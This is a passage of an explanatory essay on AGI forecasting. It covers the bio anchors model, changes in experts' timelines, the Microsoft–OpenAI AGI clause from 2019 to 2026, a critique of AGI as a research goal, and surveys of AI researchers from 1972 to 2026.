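She also acknowledged social pressure in both directions. A big revision would make her earlier judgement look bad, which gave her a reason to change her timelines too little. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years people had constantly told her that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short.

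*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing but far too low on algorithmic progress. She assumed that better algorithms made each operation 30% more useful per year, and the later estimate is 200%. In the medium-horizon example above, changing this number alone means training costs about $75 billion in 2030, instead of about $100 billion in 2045. Nostalgebraist's passing remark about algorithms turned out to be the most important criticism of the model.

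Alexander's conclusion that the forecast was about twenty years too late is premature, because transformative AI has not arrived and the model's median year is still far off. The evidence so far shows that one of the model's inputs was wrong. It is still unknown whether the model's main assumption was right that enough computing with roughly present methods will produce transformative AI.

### A contest that forecasters lost

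One of the results that surprised Cotra came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up in 2021. He paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four AI benchmarks over the next four years. One was MATH, which he had helped create from high-school mathematics competition problems. At the time, the best program scored about 7% on it, while a computer science student who disliked mathematics scored 40%.

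The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much. On 30 June 2022, Google announced that Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text, had scored 50.3%, so about four years of expected progress had happened in one. The forecasters were also too low on MMLU, where they expected 57% and Chinchilla scored 67.5%. Their forecast for a video recognition test was more accurate, and they were slightly too optimistic about a fourth benchmark, which measures how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

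The contest is good evidence because the forecasters committed to their predictions in advance and had money at stake. Its main limit is that most of the surprise came from two of the four benchmarks, both of which suit language models. A commenter on Cotra's post attributed these two results to fairly simple, mostly familiar techniques combined with a huge amount of computing. If so, the forecasters underestimated how much people would spend as much as they underestimated the methods.

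### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. In 2015, Hinton told the *New Yorker* that he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070". In March 2023 he told CBS that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but that it might now take 20 years or less. He left Google in May to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and gave a new forecast of 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

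Hinton gave three reasons for changing his mind. The first was that Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long treated as a sign of real understanding. The second was that models with perhaps a trillion connections seemed to hold far more knowledge than a person, whose brain has about 100 trillion. He took this to mean that the models' learning method might be better than the brain's. The third was that thousands of copies of a model can learn different things and then pool them directly, while people have to explain things to each other in words.

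The argument from connections is weaker than it sounds, because a model that has read more than anyone could in thousands of lifetimes will know more facts even if it learns much less from each page. The argument about copies is better because it does not depend on how well any one copy learns.

Hinton has made a premature prediction about AI before. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do the job better within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and many don't have enough of them.

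Bengio's view changed in the months after ChatGPT came out. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and said he probably wouldn't have signed it a year earlier. He had not expected machines to hold such convincing conversations so soon. In July he told a US Senate committee that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could come within a few years or decades.

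Bengio had argued for years that neural networks were good at fast, intuitive judgements but bad at slow, deliberate reasoning. In 2023 he still thought so, and still doubted that existing methods were enough for AGI. But he had shortened his estimate of how long it would take to close this gap, and now expected AGI fairly soon.

Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his mind even faster. In June 2022 he called GPT-3 clueless in the *Economist* and published some of its answers to absurd questions. One question was when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and GPT-3's answer was "October of 2016". A year later, after seeing GPT-3's successors, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon eclipse people.

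All three had thought AGI was possible but far away, and they came to expect it sooner. They are a poor sample of expert opinion, since journalists seek out famous people who have had a dramatic change of heart, and Hinton and Bengio have known each other for decades. But AI researchers in general moved in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

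### Researchers who thought something was missing

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, drew a different conclusion from the same systems. He thinks machines will reach human-level intelligence, but that predicting text won't get them there, because most of what people know about the world isn't written down. He estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the biggest language models get from text. However, much of that visual data is repetitive, and Turing's example of Helen Keller suggests that people can learn without it.

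In a January 2022 interview, for example, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it, because no text explains this. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering that the object would move. LeCun could fairly reply that describing a moving table is different from planning how to carry one through a house.

LeCun also argued that language models must go wrong in long answers. If each token has a small chance e of being a fatal mistake, an answer of n tokens is sound with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 1%, a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance of being sound. The mathematics is right, but it assumes that a model never notices and repairs an error. Later models fairly often correct their own errors, and AI systems can now complete many tasks that take people hours, according to Astral Codex Ten. LeCun's prediction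 has failed in this simple form, though his broader claim that a machine needs a model of the physical world to reach human level has not. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds such models.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks that neural networks need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. In August 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a list of GPT-3's mistakes. One test used a story about someone who adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and in GPT-3's continuation the person was dead. Later models got most of these examples right. In March 2022 Marcus wrote an article titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", but deep learning kept improving over the next year. Minerva came out three months after the article and GPT-4 a year after it, and some Microsoft researchers thought they saw "sparks"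 of AGI in GPT-4.

Marcus has a better record on reliability. He said for years that language models would keep making things up, and in 2026 they still do, though less often. He also said that scale alone would not be enough. Developers have since added other methods, including training models to reason at length before they answer and letting them run ordinary, rule-based computer programs. Nobody has tested whether a much larger GPT-3 would match today's models without these additions, so his claim about scale has been neither proved nor refuted.

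In 2022 Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that AGI would not exist by the end of 2029, and proposed five tests for it. These included cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Programs have made much more progress on converting proofs than on cooking.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and former student of Hofstadter's, has made fewer dated predictions. She mainly argues that a machine can pass a test without having the ability that the test measures in people. She and her colleagues built sets of simple visual puzzles, each based on one idea, such as "inside" or "above". In 2023, people solved 91% of them and GPT-4 solved 33%. Newer models solve about as many as people do when given the puzzles as text. But her warning still applies, because when her group asked these models in 2025 to explain the rules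 they had used, the rules they described relied on accidental features of the puzzles more often than people's did.

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, made a related argument in 2019. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a person or machine learns new skills, given what they already know and how much they practise. By this standard, a program that plays a game brilliantly after centuries of practice may not be very intelligent. Each of his ARC puzzles tests this by requiring the solver to work out a new rule from only a few examples. GPT-3 solved almost none of them. In 2024 he still said that language models mostly retrieve and recombine memorised patterns. He also said that OpenAI had delayed AGI by five to ten years by drawing everyone into the same line of research.

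Models that reason at length before answering have since done far better on ARC. Chollet regards them as a new kind of system because they search for a solution while they work, so he thinks he was right about the earlier ones. That is reasonable for the models of 2020 to 2023, but the new systems are still built around large language models, so the research he called a detour led to the improvement. In 2025 he shortened his own forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five.

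His question about efficiency remains open. A ten-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly 10,000 times as many. In 2022 Cotra had seen little evidence that models could pick up difficult new skills as quickly as people do, and today's models still need far more text than a child. A company can pay for that training once and then copy the result, so inefficient learning doesn't necessarily stop AI from doing most existing jobs. Inefficiency matters more for work nobody has done before, because there is little data to train on.

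## AGI in the strategies and contracts of large companies, since 2019

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and announced that the partnership would "deliver on the promise of artificial general intelligence" (Microsoft, 2019). Google, Meta, Amazon and Alibaba adopted similar language over the next six years. So did two newer companies, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with a similar aim, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI".

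| Company | Date | Wording | Kind of document | Definition offered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | July 2019 | "deliver on the promise of artificial general intelligence" | Press release | None |
| Google DeepMind | April 2023 | "the bold and responsible development of general AI" | Post by Google's chief executive | None |
| xAI | July 2023 | "understand the true nature of the universe" | Company website | None, and no mention of AGI |
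| Meta | January 2024 | "build general intelligence, open source it responsibly" | Instagram post by Mark Zuckerberg | None |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | "powerful AI" | Essay by Amodei | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and able to work alone for days or weeks |
| Amazon | December 2024 | "Amazon AGI SF Lab" | Company announcement | None |
| Alibaba | February 2025 | Called AGI its main objective (in Chinese, through an interpreter) | Earnings call | At least 80% of human abilities |
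| DeepSeek | Undated | "Unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity" | Slogan on company pages | None |

Only Anthropic and Alibaba offered a definition. The one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among the more demanding, although he dislikes the term AGI and thinks it has become too associated with science fiction and hype. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that a common standard was 80% of human abilities, but this is hard to apply without a list of abilities to count. Zuckerberg told The Verge, on the day of his post, that he had no short definition.

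Companies' wording about AGI is sometimes less informative than it looks. Google's post announced the merger of DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI laboratory. DeepMind had already been pursuing AGI since 2010, and the merger put people with that goal in charge of most of Google's AI research. Amazon named a whole organisation AGI in 2023, and its San Francisco laboratory works mainly on AI agents that can operate software. xAI's website did not mention AGI, but Musk said at the company's launch that he wanted to build a good AGI that would try to understand the universe. In 2025 OpenAI listed xAI and Anthropic among "other AGI labs".

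### What the statements commit a company to

OpenAI's mission has the most legal weight. Its charter is only a statement of principles, but its nonprofit's articles of incorporation also give its purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Directors of a nonprofit have to serve its stated purpose, and state attorneys general can take them to court if they don't. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, this means it must advance its stated mission and consider the interests of everyone it affects. In its *November update*, the Not For Private Gain campaign welcomed a requirement to put the mission first in decisions about safety and security, but regretted that it did not explicitly cover other matters, such as lobbying. These legal duties concern who benefits from AGI and do not oblige OpenAI to build it.

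Statements on an earnings call bind a company much less than a contract, which can oblige it to pay money or give up rights and which either side can enforce in court. Investors can sue executives who mislead them, but American law strongly protects honest statements about future plans, and Alibaba could change the main objective it gave on its call the next quarter. A few days after the call, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. This commitment is firmer because investors can check whether the money was spent.

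An executive's interviews, essays and social media posts do not commit the company to anything, but they can be good evidence of what the executive thinks, or wants job applicants to think.

### The AGI clause, 2019–2024

The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI is the only one of these documents in which reaching AGI is known to have commercial consequences. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology, but OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license only "some of our pre-AGI technologies". The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built AGI, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide when we’ve attained AGI* explains, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover it.

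The contract stayed private until it became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit in 2026. Lopatto and Field (2026), reporting on the trial for The Verge, write that the 36-page agreement defines AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's charter does. The charter is vague about which work counts, and this matters much more in a contract under which one side loses rights once AGI is reached. OpenAI's announcement of the deal had described AGI quite differently, as a system with world-class expertise in more subjects than a person could ever learn, from Curie's science to Bach's music. A system could do most paid work better than people without having the musical expertise described in the announcement.

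The vagueness about AGI mattered little in 2019, when OpenAI had almost nothing to sell. OpenAI got its money without giving investors rights to AGI, its eventual goal. In a 2018 term sheet, it had already warned potential investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody knew what role money would play after AGI. Microsoft got a large cloud customer, and its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expected to make far more from selling computing than from the investment itself. Microsoft also supplied 85% of the partners' capital, which gave it an effective veto over major OpenAI decisions, including changes to its structure, according to court documents that GeekWire examined.

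The clause excluding AGI from Microsoft's licence became a greater risk to Microsoft as OpenAI's technology became more valuable. By early 2023 Microsoft had invested about $13 billion. OpenAI's board had the power to declare AGI, and Microsoft had no seat on it. When the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft heard about it only 10 to 15 minutes before he did. In his first lawsuit against OpenAI, in February 2024, Musk asked a court to find that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He withdrew the suit a few months later.

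### The $100 billion test

In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The news site The Information reported this in December 2024, from documents that OpenAI had given to investors, and Willison (2026) quotes a summary of that report in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the test as an addition to the old definition, so a system would have to meet both.

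The new test favoured Microsoft, because OpenAI could no longer cut Microsoft off before being able to pay it. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, most of the $100 billion. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI* explains that the target was also due to grow by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation, until OpenAI met it, so it would have doubled in less than four years. If the AGI test rose along with what investors were owed, the test would have become harder to meet every year.

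A dollar figure is more precise than "most economically valuable work", but profit is a poor measure of general intelligence. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising. A company that had AGI might make much less if several competitors also had it and they all cut their prices. The test was also less precise than it looked, because judging whether a system could generate the required profits meant making a forecast. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so it and Microsoft could have argued for years about whether a particular system was capable of earning $100 billion.

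### The expert panel of October 2025

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its capped-profit business into a public benefit corporation, but Microsoft could block the change. A large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on the change happening by the end of the year. Microsoft, in turn, wanted protection against a declaration of AGI. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* called a legal dispute almost inevitable because the terms were so opaque and the sums so large.

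The two companies announced a new agreement on 28 October. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but OpenAI (2025) wrote that an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032, and would now include models built after AGI. Several other terms still depended on AGI:

- Microsoft's licence, and Azure's position as the only cloud selling direct access to OpenAI's models, would stay exclusive until AGI.
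- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft gained more than OpenAI on AGI. It could no longer suddenly lose access to OpenAI's best models, and it was free to pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. Field (2025), in *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, called Microsoft a new entrant in the race, though Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Change Partnership Yet Again* notes that it had more or less started already, under the name "superintelligence". Microsoft also ended up with about 27% of OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from it. OpenAI got its new structure and could buy computing from any company. Six days later, it signed a seven-year deal with Amazon.

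With the panel, OpenAI would no longer be the only judge of whether it had reached AGI. But Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that nobody had explained how the panel would work or which definition of AGI it would use. The article also put OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at roughly 20% of revenue. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was more than $20 billion, so each year without a verdict would have been worth at least $4 billion to Microsoft. OpenAI would have benefited from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, and each could have found respectable experts to support its side.

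By then the leaders of both companies had distanced themselves from the term. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, Altman called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already scoffed at the idea of a company declaring that it had reached AGI. Altman now preferred to talk about a fully autonomous AI researcher, which he hoped to have by March 2028, and said OpenAI would define what that meant when the time came.

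### The end of the clause

In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, had not changed. The clause ended two months later. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which cites The Information, the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell AI products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared might break their contract. Azure's exclusivity was due to last until OpenAI reached AGI, so OpenAI could end it only by persuading the panel that it had built AGI or by renegotiating.

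On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced renegotiated terms with Microsoft that let it sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or explain what happened to Microsoft's access to research methods. Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause had ended, and The Verge came to the same conclusion.

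OpenAI gained the ability to sell through Amazon and a cap on its payments to Microsoft, which GeekWire reported was $38 billion. At a 20% share, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion of revenue. Microsoft no longer risked losing these payments if AGI was declared. It also stopped paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure.

The new terms replace AGI with dates, such as 2030, and a sum of money, $38 billion paid by OpenAI. Both are easy to check. For seven years the companies had relied on a condition that neither could measure, and this mattered more as more rights and payments came to depend on it.

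### Why companies state the goal

The evidence is clearest for recruitment. When Musk and Altman were drafting OpenAI's launch announcement in December 2015, Musk wrote in an email that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". The email is among the exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Musk admitted in his draft that the pay would be low compared with what others offered, so the project needed something else to attract people. Two months later, in an email that OpenAI has since published, he wrote that he wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant within six to nine months so that "key talent around the world" would take notice.

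Zuckerberg gave the same reason in 2024, telling The Verge it was important to say that Meta was building general intelligence because many of the best researchers want to work on the more ambitious problems. Such researchers are expensive to hire. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after Altman's dismissal, Microsoft calculated that hiring them all would cost about $25 billion.

OpenAI's ambitious goal wasn't what persuaded Microsoft to invest, though such a goal might also help a company raise money. In 2017 Microsoft turned down OpenAI's request for a huge amount of computing power to train a program for the video game *Dota 2*, because Microsoft would have lost too much money. In January 2018 its head of AI research, Harry Shum, told colleagues that he had visited OpenAI and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained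 that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the chips that train AI models).

Microsoft changed its mind mainly because of Google. In June 2019, Scott emailed Nadella and Bill Gates that he had looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google in training AI models and "got very, very worried". Nadella forwarded the email to Hood to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. Gates would have preferred to build the technology in-house. Nadella later testified that he and Scott had decided OpenAI's work on language models was more promising than the alternatives. He was still worried about competition in April 2022, when he wrote that Microsoft might become "the next IBM" and OpenAI the next Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’*.

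Rivalry with Google also explains why OpenAI needed so much money. Altman told Musk in 2020 that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft was the least bad way to get them. The goal of building AGI helped justify those sums, since investors would not normally spend billions on a writing assistant. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) connected all three motives, arguing that its new structure would help it compete for "capital and top talent" in pursuit of its mission.

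DeepSeek is a counterexample to the idea that AGI is mainly a sales pitch. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI and that it had no plans to raise money in the short term. His hedge fund was paying for the research, so he was not trying to impress investors, though he may have wanted to attract researchers.

Private correspondence also indicates that OpenAI's founders believed in the goal. Musk wrote in 2015 that if he really thought AI might be the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence, "then action should follow belief". In August 2018 Altman told Musk that he would probably take no shares in OpenAI, but might want some if it turned out to be building something valuable other than AGI. This suggests that AGI was more than a slogan to Altman, although he was writing to a donor he wanted to keep.

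Nothing comparable has come out about Microsoft. In 2018 its chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, suggested to OpenAI that they work on extending human intellect with AI rather than on outperforming people, and sensed little interest. By 2026 Microsoft had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue from its relationship with OpenAI, according to testimony reported by Quartz (2026). Microsoft's 2019 press release is good evidence that it wanted to partner with people pursuing AGI, but weak evidence that its executives expected them to succeed.

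### Whether AGI is a good goal for research

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, think the field should drop the goal. They are sixteen researchers from universities, non-profits and companies, including Google. They describe six "traps" that they believe talk of AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus.** People use the same word for different goals and assume they agree.
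- **Supercharging bad science.** Vague goals lead to vague experiments, which almost any result can seem to support.
- **Presuming value-neutrality.** A definition of intelligence includes a judgement about which abilities matter, but people present it as purely technical.
- **Goal lottery.** Money, luck or fashion decides which goal wins. They give OpenAI's economic definition as an example, along with the habit of chasing top benchmark scores.
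- **Generality debt.** Researchers rely on a system being "general" to put off deciding what it is for and how to test it.
- **Normalized exclusion.** Experts in other fields, and the people whom AI will affect, have little say in what researchers try to build.

They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and involve more people in choosing them.

Microsoft and OpenAI had good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, but couldn't agree on a lasting definition of AGI for their contract's AGI clause, which strongly supports the point about consensus. Microsoft also invested more from fear of Google than because of any scientific case for AGI, and this fits the idea of a goal lottery.

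The claim about bad science is less well supported. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give examples of inflated claims and unreliable benchmarks, but they don't compare research on AGI with other AI research, so we can't tell how much of the problem comes from pursuing AGI. Benchmark chasing is also common in work on narrow tasks. Researchers could test the claim by checking whether results from papers that invoke AGI fail to replicate more often than similar results from other papers.

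Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that a better definition would be enough to defend AGI as a goal. They cite Morris and colleagues' grid of performance and generality as a good attempt at one, and concede that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. But they think AGI attracts people because it offers the whole field a single vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and that words like "intelligence" will attract hype however carefully anyone defines them. If the field must have one overall goal, they would choose "supporting and benefiting human beings".

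That alternative is at least as vague as AGI. There are established ways to find out whether a technology meets the needs of patients or customers, but they work because someone has first chosen a particular group and a particular need. AGI likewise becomes measurable once someone lists the tasks.

Another defence is that aiming at generality has worked. GPT-3 could do many tasks that nobody had built it for, and a field that funded only specific applications might have taken much longer to discover this. But GPT-3's developers trained it on a very specific objective, predicting the next token, and could measure their progress precisely, so its success is better evidence for building general systems than for setting vague goals.

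A company can pursue AGI and narrower goals together. AGI was DeepMind's main goal, but its founders also always intended to use AI for science. Its program AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins, won Demis Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold is a good argument for pursuing specific goals, but the goal of AGI had attracted many of the investors and staff who made it possible.

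There is a stronger case for discussing AGI openly, even among people who don't want to build it. If researchers became as reluctant to discuss it as they were in the 1990s, companies would probably keep pursuing it, with less outside scrutiny of what they meant by it. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't ask researchers to stop discussing AGI, and their paper contributes to that scrutiny.

Their best argument is that the field should support many approaches. They note that it neglected neural networks for decades, for reasons that turned out to be wrong, while companies invested heavily in expert systems. AGI research was itself once an unpopular minority interest, so supporting many approaches would have helped it too. This is a good reason to pursue other goals alongside AGI, but not for everyone to abandon it.

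Variety in research goals is also easier to recommend than to achieve. A university department can choose its own goals, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that even the top research universities have only a fraction of the computing power of large companies. Academics who want to study the most capable models therefore mostly have to study those companies chose to build.

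## What surveys of AI researchers have found, 1972–2026

Most AI researchers have never published a forecast of AGI, so surveys are the best evidence of what they expect as a group. In January 2015, AI Impacts knew of twelve surveys on when human-level AI would arrive, and researchers have run more since. The questions and the kinds of people surveyed varied, so the forecast dates don't form a single series.

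### The polls one by one

The British AI researcher Donald Michie ran the earliest well-known poll in 1972. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI how long it would take for computers to show intelligence at an adult human level. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. The typical specialist was already much more cautious than Herbert Simon, whose twenty-year deadline for machines to do any work had not yet passed. The longest option was "more than 50 years", so nobody could answer "never".

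In 2006, Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50 to mark fifty years since the original workshop. Participants voted on when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, a phrase that echoes the workshop's 1955 proposal. Of the 123 who voted, 50 chose "never", 50 chose "more than 50 years", and 23 expected it sooner.

People at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on AGI, were far more hopeful. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 of them, and the median estimate for when a machine could pass a Turing test was about 2040. The sample was very small, and everyone in it had chosen to attend a meeting about building AGI.

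Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. They used the older and easier definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers only most professions. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance by 2040, though the median among the 29 highly cited AI authors was 2050. Respondents could also answer "never", and 1% said the chance would never reach 10%, 4% that it would never reach 50%, and 16% that it would never reach 90%. The last group could include people who thought HLMI likely, such as someone who gave it an 80% chance of ever arriving.

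Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, distrusted that sample. In 2016 he polled the Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an honour for senior researchers, and 80 of 193 replied. He asked when we would achieve superintelligence, which Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Nobody expected it within 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never". Etzioni added the last two figures and concluded that 92.5% thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. That reads too much into "more than 25 years", an answer that covers 2045 as well as 2500.

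Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in late 2019 and published the results as *Forecasting AI Progress* in 2022. They defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. As AI Impacts pointed out in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), Zhang's team changed many questions from the 2016 survey, so the two surveys' answers are not directly comparable.

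AI Impacts has run four rounds of its survey. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the newest. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026.

| Survey | Sample | Response rate | What has to happen | Median year | "Never" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michie, 1972 | 67 computer scientists | – | Adult human-level intelligence | 2022 | Not an option |
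| AI@50, 2006 | 123 conference participants | – | Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 | 41% |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | – | A machine passes a Turing test | 2040 | – |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170, mostly from two conferences | 31% | Machines do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 | 4% |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 AAAI Fellows | 41% | Superintelligence | After 2041 | 25% |
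| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 authors | 21% | HLMI (every task, better and more cheaply) | 2061 | Not an option |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 researchers | 17% | Machines beat the median worker at over 90% of paid tasks | 2060 | – |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 authors | 17% | HLMI | 2059 | Not an option |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors | 15% | HLMI | 2047 | Not an option |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 authors | 10% | HLMI | 2042 | Not an option |
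| LEAP, 2026 | Standing panel of experts | – | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | Not an option |

The median forecast rose from 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's poll to 2061 in the first AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts asked about a much more demanding kind of machine, and it surveyed authors at technical conferences rather than people who had attended a meeting about AGI. The later date therefore does not mean that researchers became more pessimistic in the three years between the surveys.

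### How many said "never"

The "never" column comes closest to directly testing the claim that experts once thought AGI impossible. Its highest figure, 41%, comes from 2006, and a small poll in October 2026 found 3.9%. Judging by these two figures alone, the belief that AGI is impossible appears to have fallen sharply.

The figures in between don't fit that account, since Müller and Bostrom found 4% in 2012–13 and Etzioni found 25% three years later. The wording of the questions explains this better than the passage of time. Etzioni asked about superintelligence, and someone can think that impossible and still expect machines to match people. The AI@50 wording, "every aspect of human intelligence", may have made some voters think of feelings or consciousness, which the usual definitions of AGI leave out.

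Müller and Bostrom's question and the 2026 one are fairly similar, since both were about machines at roughly the level of a capable person. About 4% of respondents answered "never" in each survey. The samples are too different to prove that this share stayed the same, but they give no sign that it fell.

"Never" is also a weaker claim than "impossible in principle". A person might choose it because they expect researchers to give up, or civilisation to collapse, before anyone succeeds. Michie didn't offer "never" as an option, so none of these polls measured that belief before 2006. The surveys therefore show that a large minority at one conference answered "never" to a very broad question, but not how many researchers thought AGI impossible in the 1970s or the 1990s.

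### From answers to a single date

AI Impacts has asked almost identical questions in every round, which makes its series the best record of change. It asks about timing in two ways and randomly assigns each respondent one of them. Some respondents give the probability that high-level machine intelligence will exist within a given number of years, such as 10 or 20 (the fixed-years framing). Others give the number of years until that probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities framing).

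The fixed-years framing tends to produce later forecasts than the other framing, even though both are ways to get the same information and respondents are split between them at random. In the 2023 answers on full automation of labour (FAOL) that Adamczewski reanalysed, one group's median was 70 years for a 50% chance, while half of the other group put the chance within 50 years at 10% or less. Someone who held both views would have to put at least 40 percentage points of that 50% chance between years 50 and 70.

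The curves that AI Impacts fits to each person's answers, and then averages, come from a family called gamma distributions. The method picks the one whose probabilities are closest to those the person gave. Suppose that a survey had only two respondents, Ana and Ben:

1. Ana says that the chance of HLMI will reach 10% in about 1.5 years, 50% in 10 years and 90% in 33 years. Ben says 15, 100 and 332 years.
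2. Both sets of answers happen to fit the simplest gamma curve, in which HLMI is equally likely to arrive in any year if it hasn't already. After *t* years, Ana's probability is 1 − 2^(−t/10) and Ben's is 1 − 2^(−t/100).
3. After 26 years, Ana's probability is 84% and Ben's is 16%. The average is 50%.
4. The survey therefore reports a 50% chance of HLMI in 26 years.

The average of Ana's and Ben's own 50% dates is 55 years away, more than twice as far off as the 50% date from averaging their curves. The averaged curve reaches 50% earlier because Ana soon becomes almost certain, so Ben's probability can still be very low at that point.

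If a third respondent, Cara, has a 50% date 200 years away and a curve of the same shape, the average curve reaches 50% after about 59 years. Adamczewski takes the median probability at each date instead of the average. Ben's probability is always the middle one here, so the median curve reaches 50% after 100 years. Readers can't tell from the headline year alone how much it depends on the respondents' answers and how much on the method of combining them.

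### What moved between the rounds

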